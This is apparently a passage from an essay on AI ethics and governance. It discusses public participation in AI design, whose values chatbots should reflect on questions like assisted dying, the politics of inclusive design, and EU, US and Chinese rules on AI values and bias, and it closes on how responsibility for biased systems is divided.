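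People can also build tools for their own purposes. *Power to the People?* (2022) mentions Turkopticon, which lets workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, review the people who hire them. Workers can use it to avoid bad employers without those employers' permission, whereas OpenAI's participants needed OpenAI to accept their proposals.

The samples in these studies were unrepresentative in different ways. Nearly everyone in the Pittsburgh project was white. The people who eat the donated food did not take part, partly because 412 Food Rescue had no contact details for them, so the charities' staff spoke for them. Huang and colleagues had a much more representative sample of Americans, but Anthropic's models have users in many other countries. OpenAI recruited more widely but still left out everyone who can't read English.

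Whether a small group of volunteers is enough depends on what the organisers want to learn. A few volunteers can show that some drivers don't mind a longer trip, but they can't give a reliable estimate of how many do. It is a mistake for organisers to treat a small group's votes as the will of everyone affected. Huang and colleagues were careful not to claim that their participants represented the will of the American public.

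### How to tell whether it made a difference

The number of people who took part is poor evidence that they changed anything. Their influence is easier to show if the organisation wrote down what it planned to do before asking anyone. If a council plans to delete unfinished claims after 30 days, consults 500 applicants and keeps that limit, the consultation may have confirmed a good decision, but it did not change it. If the council instead extends the limit to 60 days because applicants explained how long employers take to send payslips, it can point to both the change and the reason.

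Researchers can make a similar comparison with software. Lee and colleagues could run only the three employees' models on the same 1,760 donations, leaving out the 20 models of recipients, volunteers and donors. If the food went to nearly the same charities, then those 20 people had little influence on the recommendations. Anthropic's staff could write a second version of their constitution in the public's positive style, and the researchers could train several models on that version and several on the public's constitution. A consistent difference in bias between the two groups of models would be much better evidence that the public had contributed something the staff would not have.

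OpenAI could ask a new group of people to rank answers from before and after the change to its rules, without telling them which were which. The answers would need to be real ones from ChatGPT, since a model may not follow the new wording.

None of these comparisons would show whether participants have any power when the owner disagrees with them. Cases of actual disagreement would be the most useful for that. The change to the rule on political content is weak evidence because it clarified a rule OpenAI already had. If 412 Food Rescue used the program every day, it could count how often dispatchers rejected the top recommendation and check whether they did so mainly when the other groups had outvoted the staff.

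## Whose values should be built in, and who should decide?

The charities and volunteers in Pittsburgh disagreed about how to share out food, but they all wanted hungry people to get it. People who ask a chatbot moral questions often don't share even a basic goal like that. A user might ask whether it is wrong for a doctor to help a dying patient end their life. The chatbot could answer yes or no, set out the arguments, or decline to take a side. Its developer has to choose among these responses, even if only by leaving the choice to the people who rate the answers.

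### Five answers to one moral question

The legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron argues for elected legislatures in *Law and Disagreement* (1999). He says that people disagree about justice in good faith, and that a vote gives each person's judgement equal weight when nobody can prove that theirs is right. His argument is convincing for software that the state makes people use. Danielle Johnson had no alternative to Universal Credit, so she should be able to vote out the people who set its rules. But a minister can only decide on issues that officials raise, and nobody seems to have told the minister about early paydays.

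Waldron's argument helps less with the chatbot. A parliament that legalises assisted dying has decided what doctors may do, and some members who voted for it may still think it wrong. If parliament also prescribed the chatbot's answer on assisted dying, it would be telling citizens what to think, and the next parliament could prescribe the opposite. The same chatbot also has users in countries with different laws.

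Another answer is to let developers choose the values, with competition to restrain them. The economist Milton Friedman argued in *Capitalism and Freedom* (1962) that a market lets people who disagree each get what they want, while a vote leaves the minority with the majority's choice. A Catholic publisher could offer a chatbot that calls assisted dying wrong, and a humanist association could offer one that defends it.

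But competition protects only people who can leave. The job applicants whom pymetrics' models rejected were not its customers. Its customers were employers, who had little reason to complain. The publisher and the association might also build on the same company's model, because few companies can afford to train a leading one. One of Friedman's own arguments counts against leaving moral questions to a developer's staff. In a 1970 essay on the social responsibility of business, he objected that executives who spend shareholders' money on social causes are in effect taxing people without having been elected. Much the same objection applies to engineers who train a chatbot to favour assisted dying because they favour it.

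Many political theorists hold that the people a decision affects should have a say in it. For assisted dying, those people include dying patients and their relatives, doctors, and disabled people who fear pressure to end their lives. They know things that a developer's staff may not, but they disagree with each other at least as sharply as everyone else does. Another problem, which Robert Goodin (2007) raises in *Enfranchising All Affected Interests, and Its Alternatives*, is that who is affected depends on what gets decided. He concludes that the principle, taken seriously, would give almost everyone a vote on almost everything. Developers have asked broad samples of the public to help write their rules, but they kept the final decision. The principle works better for a system with a limited reach, such as a program that sends food to charities in one city.

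Perhaps each user should decide. In *How should AI systems behave, and who should decide?* (2023), OpenAI proposed letting users define their AI's values "within broad bounds". A user could then ask for a Catholic answer one day and a utilitarian one the next. This suits questions of conscience, because the person who has to live with the answer chooses the values behind it.

Even when users can adjust a system's values, somebody has to set the limits and choose the defaults for people who never open the settings. A user who asks about assisted dying may be thinking of ending their own life, and a chatbot should respond to that possibility whatever the settings are. Adjustable systems also give control to the user, who may not be the person with the most at stake. If an employer can adjust the values in its hiring software, applicants are subject to the employer's values instead of the supplier's.

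The remaining view is that a system should be as neutral as possible. Ronald Dworkin argued in his essay *Liberalism* (1978) that a government treats citizens as equals only if it stays neutral about what makes a life good. A company whose chatbot talks to hundreds of millions of people might have a similar duty. If so, the chatbot should, for example, set out the arguments about assisted dying and let the user decide.

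Even a balanced answer requires choices. "Assisted suicide" and "assisted dying" describe the same act, and each side objects to the other's term. The developer must also decide which questions deserve two sides. Nobody wants a balanced answer about whether slavery was wrong, because we think the matter is settled, but that is itself a moral judgement. In *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible*, Fisher, Appel and colleagues (2025) accept that full neutrality is out of reach and propose ways to approximate it, such as presenting several reasonable views. Their position seems right, because an answer that presents both sides fairly may still have a slant, but it leaves users freer to form their own view than an answer that tells them what to think.

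The best answer depends on whether people can avoid using the system. When they can't, as with software that courts use or that decides who gets benefits, elected bodies have the best claim to decide, and affected people should help those bodies find out what the rules do. A chatbot that anyone can close needs less central control, so an even-handed default that users can change is a reasonable compromise. But that compromise reflects liberal values, and a user who believes that a decent society should condemn assisted dying will not see an even-handed default as neutral.

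### Inclusiveness is a value too

The same complaint applies to inclusive design. A council that refuses to release its benefits form until the form passes an accessibility test has institutionalised a value, as Macnish warned, although the council did so deliberately. People who do not share that value have to live with it, just as non-binary patients have to live with the clinic's two options.

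Donald Trump made this objection American policy in July 2025 with an executive order, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025). The order calls "diversity, equity, and inclusion" (DEI) one of the most pervasive and destructive ideologies that developers build into AI, and counts systemic racism and "unconscious bias" among DEI's concepts. Mittelstadt had recommended inclusiveness as a defence against implicit bias, but the order treats the belief that people have such biases as part of the ideology to be kept out.

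Trump also claimed to speak for the public, saying that the American people "do not want woke Marxist lunacy in the AI models", according to Axios' *Trump signs executive order to bar "woke" AI from federal dollars* (2025). This was an appeal to democracy, but it accompanied an order from one elected official rather than a vote in Congress.

The order's strongest example is an image generator that changed the race or sex of popes, Vikings and America's Founding Fathers. Even someone who wants more women in pictures of doctors can agree that this was a mistake, because someone who asks for a picture of the Founding Fathers is asking for particular people. Inclusiveness did harm in this case because it overrode accuracy. The example has little bearing on accessibility problems, such as a benefits form that a blind person can't finish.

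Fixing the benefits form is also easier to defend than the objection suggests. If the law makes blind people eligible for the benefit, a form they can't complete undermines the law's purpose. The council can fix it without adopting any general theory of equity, and a taxpayer who dislikes the word "inclusion" has no obvious reason to object. But this defence depends on a decision a legislature has already made. If no law covers a third gender option on the clinic's form, the defence can't settle whether the clinic should offer one, which people disagree about.

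Defenders of inclusive design can reply that people who disagree about outcomes may still accept a fair way of deciding. In *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (2020), the philosopher Iason Gabriel argues that the task is to find principles that people with different moral beliefs could endorse, not to discover the one true morality and program it in. One method he considers comes from John Rawls, who asked what rules people would choose behind a "veil of ignorance", without knowing their own position in society.

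In *Using the Veil of Ignorance to align AI systems with principles of justice*, Weidinger, McKee and colleagues (2023) asked participants to choose a principle for an AI assistant in a wood-gathering game where some players had much better land than others. The assistant could either raise the group's total harvest or prioritize helping the worst-off player. Participants who did not yet know which land they would get were more likely to prioritize the worst-off than those who did.

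The experiment suggests that people are less self-serving when they don't know their own position. This would help less with the question about assisted dying. People who disagree about that are mostly not defending their own share of anything, so hiding their position from them would not change the disagreement. The researchers also supplied the two principles, and whoever writes the options influences the outcome.

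A deeper weakness of the appeal to procedure is that people disagree about which procedures are fair. In Pittsburgh, giving each group an equal vote could have sent the food to a different charity. Someone who thinks scripture or experts should settle moral questions will not accept any procedure that counts everyone equally. A vote to choose the procedure would need its own rules. Eventually the defender has to say that people deserve an equal say, which is itself a value, though a widely shared one.

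A second reply is that leaving designers alone is no more neutral than asking them to design inclusively. If nobody requires the clinic to reconsider its form, patients still get only two options. Opponents of inclusive design therefore can't claim that their own preference is free of values.

The reply that every design favours some values is correct, but it doesn't show that a design should favour inclusiveness. A government that wants software to promote patriotism could make the same argument. A person might also reasonably resent a value that somebody in authority imposed more than one that arrived by accident, even if the effects are the same. The reply does require both sides to defend the values they want by how those values affect people.

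### How three governments have answered

The European Union, the United States and China have each written rules about which values AI should have. The European provision is Article 95 of the AI Act, *Codes of conduct for voluntary application of specific requirements*. China's provision is in the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services, which took effect on 15 August 2023.

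| | What it calls for | Who has to comply | If they don't |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU, Article 95 | Codes of conduct on matters such as inclusive design | Officials must help to get codes written; companies may ignore them | No penalty for companies |
| US order of July 2025 | Truthful and ideologically neutral language models | Federal agencies, and their suppliers through contracts | The agency can end the contract and charge the supplier for removing the model |
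| China's Interim Measures | Content that upholds core socialist values; no discrimination | Companies that offer generative AI to the public in mainland China, and their users | Warnings, orders to correct the problem, suspension of the service |

Europe comes closest to adopting the remedy Mittelstadt proposed, but does the least to enforce it. Article 95 of the EU's AI Act says a code of conduct might cover inclusive and diverse design, diverse development teams, stakeholder participation, accessibility and gender equality. Recital 165, an introductory passage of the Act, adds gender balance in teams and suggests involving trade unions and consumer organisations, according to the text reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya.

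A single company can write its own code of conduct, according to *Codes of conduct, confidentiality and penalties*, a guide by another law firm, CMS. The code should have clear objectives and indicators to measure them, but the company can choose easy ones. It might count the women on its team, although the Columbia experiment found no evidence that women wrote less biased programs. Counting the people who fail to finish a form would be more useful, but also more embarrassing for the company. The European Commission must review the codes' effectiveness within two years of the Act's application and every three years after that.

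An amendment that the European Union signed on 8 July 2026 kept codes on inclusive design voluntary. In Article 95, it changed only the last paragraph, so that officials who encourage codes must consider the needs of somewhat larger companies as well as small ones. The amendment also gave the EU's AI Office considerable power over systems, such as chatbots, whose developer also made the underlying model. The Office can enter a company's premises, question its staff, order access to its systems and fine it. But it can't use these powers against a company for having no code on inclusive design, because the law doesn't require one.

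The Act does require developers of high-risk systems, such as hiring software, to examine their data for bias. Under the amendment, this requirement applies from 2 December 2027 for hiring and similar uses, and from August 2028 for AI in products such as medical devices.

The American order governs what agencies buy, not what values private companies build into the models they sell to the public. The models agencies buy must be truthful when users want facts, and developers must not "intentionally encode partisan or ideological judgments" in their output unless the user asks for them or can readily see them. Because of the word "intentionally", the rule does not cover the values that worried Macnish most, those that developers build in unwittingly. A supplier can also satisfy the neutrality rule by being open about its judgements, for example by disclosing the instructions and specifications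 it gives the model. In that respect the order is closer to a disclosure rule than its title suggests.

In December 2025, the Office of Management and Budget followed with guidance, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025). It repeats the neutrality rule but drops the words "such as DEI" after "ideological dogmas". Agencies must obtain from a supplier an acceptable use policy, a summary of the model or its data, instructions for users, and a way for users to report biased answers. They may ask for more, including the results of tests with paired political questions and an account of any changes made to satisfy another government's rules, which as worded would include state rules such as California's. National security systems are exempt, and the guidance expires after two years unless the Office extends it.

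The policy analyst Merve Hickok objected that suppliers would largely be evaluating themselves. In Lawfare, Hickok (2026) also criticised the weak scrutiny of existing contracts, which agencies need to change only "to the extent practicable".

The General Services Administration (GSA), which buys for much of the government, then had to turn neutrality into a contract clause. Its first draft, in March 2026, named DEI as a dogma. The second, in June, dropped this but still required "unbiased AI principles", according to Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026). The journalist K. Sophie Will reported in *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* (2026) that Palantir, Microsoft and Nvidia were among the companies that objected to the second draft. A coalition that included the privacy group EPIC warned that the principles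 were technically infeasible, poorly defined and open to political misuse, since nobody had explained how to measure "objectivity".

The final clause, which took effect on 19 October, omits most of that language. Contractors must now make "reasonable efforts" to have their models answer factual questions accurately, as Will (2026) explains in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*. But the government may test a model for "unsolicited ideological content" and any other factors it chooses, and may suspend its use at any time. If the government ends a contract because of the contractor's failings, the contractor pays at most 25% of the affected order's value towards removing the model.

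The GSA had the same trouble as any team that tries to turn a value into a requirement, so it gave up on defining neutrality and kept the right to judge it case by case. A contractor whose chatbot sets out both sides of the assisted dying debate can't tell from the clause whether the chatbot would pass. It probably would, since the user asked, but an official who thought one side's arguments sounded too convincing could suspend the model without citing a rule.

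Chinese regulators have gone furthest in making a value testable. Companies whose services could influence public opinion must undergo a security assessment and register their algorithms. A technical document published in 2024 by China's cybersecurity standards committee specifies how to test a model. Companies need one bank of questions the model should refuse and another of questions it should answer, including some on sensitive subjects. The model must refuse at least 95% of the first bank and no more than 5% of the second.

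China's core socialist values are less distinctive than the name implies. The Communist Party's official list of twelve includes democracy, freedom, equality and justice, along with patriotism and harmony. The Interim Measures also forbid discrimination on grounds such as ethnicity, sex, age and health, which an advocate of inclusive design could support. The Chinese rules stand out because of who interprets them. The Measures ban content that incites people to overthrow the socialist system, but officials decide what counts as incitement, and citizens can't vote those officials out. A list of widely accepted values is therefore poor evidence of whose values a system has.

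### Who answers for a value nobody noticed?

All three governments direct their rules at organisations. It is harder to say whether an individual designer deserves blame, especially one who did not know a value had got into the software. According to the Council of Europe's *Common ethical challenges in AI*, blame is justified only if a person had some control over an action and some intention in doing it. The programmer who copied the clinic's two-option field controlled the form completely but did not intend to exclude anybody.

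That need not settle the matter, because people can be to blame for not knowing something. In *Culpable Ignorance* (1983), the philosopher Holly Smith discusses a doctor who gives a premature baby too much oxygen and damages its sight. The doctor meant well but hadn't bothered to read a recent journal that explained the danger. If we blame the doctor, it is for the earlier failure to keep up. By the same reasoning, a programmer is not at fault for missing a proxy that nobody had heard of, but is at fault for never testing whether a hiring program's result changes when only the applicant's gender does, since that test takes minutes.

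*Culpability and Ignorance* (Rosen, 2003) is more sceptical. If the doctor sincerely didn't realise they needed to read the journal, that too was ignorance, and we have to ask whether they were to blame for it. Rosen argues that the doctor is blameless unless we can trace the ignorance back to a moment when they knowingly did the wrong thing. Many programmers would be blameless by this argument, since it never occurred to them that a field copied from an old form needed checking.

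Professional standards are a practical way round this. Once a profession has told its members to run a check, they can hardly claim that it never occurred to them. A paper for the Council of Europe's biomedicine committee suggests that engineers may need a code like the Hippocratic oath, and proposes implicit bias training for them. The evidence for such training is poor, and a code has to be specific to do any good, because a principle like "avoid harm" doesn't tell anyone to look for gaps in employment. In *Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?*, McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill (2018) gave 168 students and professional developers a set of ethical dilemmas. Telling some of them to consider their profession's existing code made no observable difference to their decisions.

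A clinic can have a duty to give its patients a working form even if no one who made the faulty one was to blame, much as a manufacturer may have to pay for an injury from a faulty product without having been careless. After forty complaints, the manager can no longer claim not to have noticed the problem, so keeping the form's two options is a choice, whatever the programmer knew.

The Council of Europe points out that when several parties build a system, each may assume that another is taking care of the ethics. It adds that machine learning may justifiably reduce the blame on designers, who no longer have "control of the behaviour of the machine in every detail". Designers should still be responsible for most of what the system does, because even if they can't predict each output, they chose the data and the objective, and they can count who gets turned away.

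A sensible way to divide responsibility is by who made each decision. A client that asks for "the letter of the law" should answer for the 498 tickets that instruction produced. The programmer's employer should answer for how much time it allows for testing and whether it listens to warnings. The programmer should answer for the choices the others left open, such as the ten-second cutoff, and for telling them about those gaps. Francine told her managers about the harm to migrant families, but an executive overruled her, so that executive is responsible for the company's decision to go ahead.

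The GSA tried to write down a division of this kind. Its June draft defined four roles, each with its own duties: the developer that trains a model, the operator that runs it, the integrator that adapts it for a particular job, and the provider that delivers the finished product. Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* (2026) explains that the final version drops these definitions. The main contractor is responsible to the government for the whole system and must pass duties on to subcontractors that work on the model and handle government data. It has 72 hours to report a serious breach and seven days to report a change that makes the model's output materially more biased.

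With one contractor in charge, an agency at least knows whom to contact, but that contractor may be a reseller that has never seen the training data. The December guidance acknowledges that how much a reseller can find out depends on how willing the developer is to help. The contractor must therefore use its "best efforts" to vet its subcontractors. If it does so and a biased system still gets through, it will probably argue that it did all it could.

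The EU has tried to deal with the reseller's problem by requiring the other companies to share information. Under Article 25 of the AI Act, a company that substantially modifies a high-risk system takes over the original provider's duties, and the original provider has to give it the information it needs. Suppliers of components must agree in writing what information and help they will provide. The July 2026 amendment made breaches of these duties subject to fines. If an employer's supplier retrains a hiring model and then finds that it rejects mothers, the original developer can't simply refuse to explain how the model works. But these duties do not apply until December 2027, so until then the supplier has to rely on its contract.
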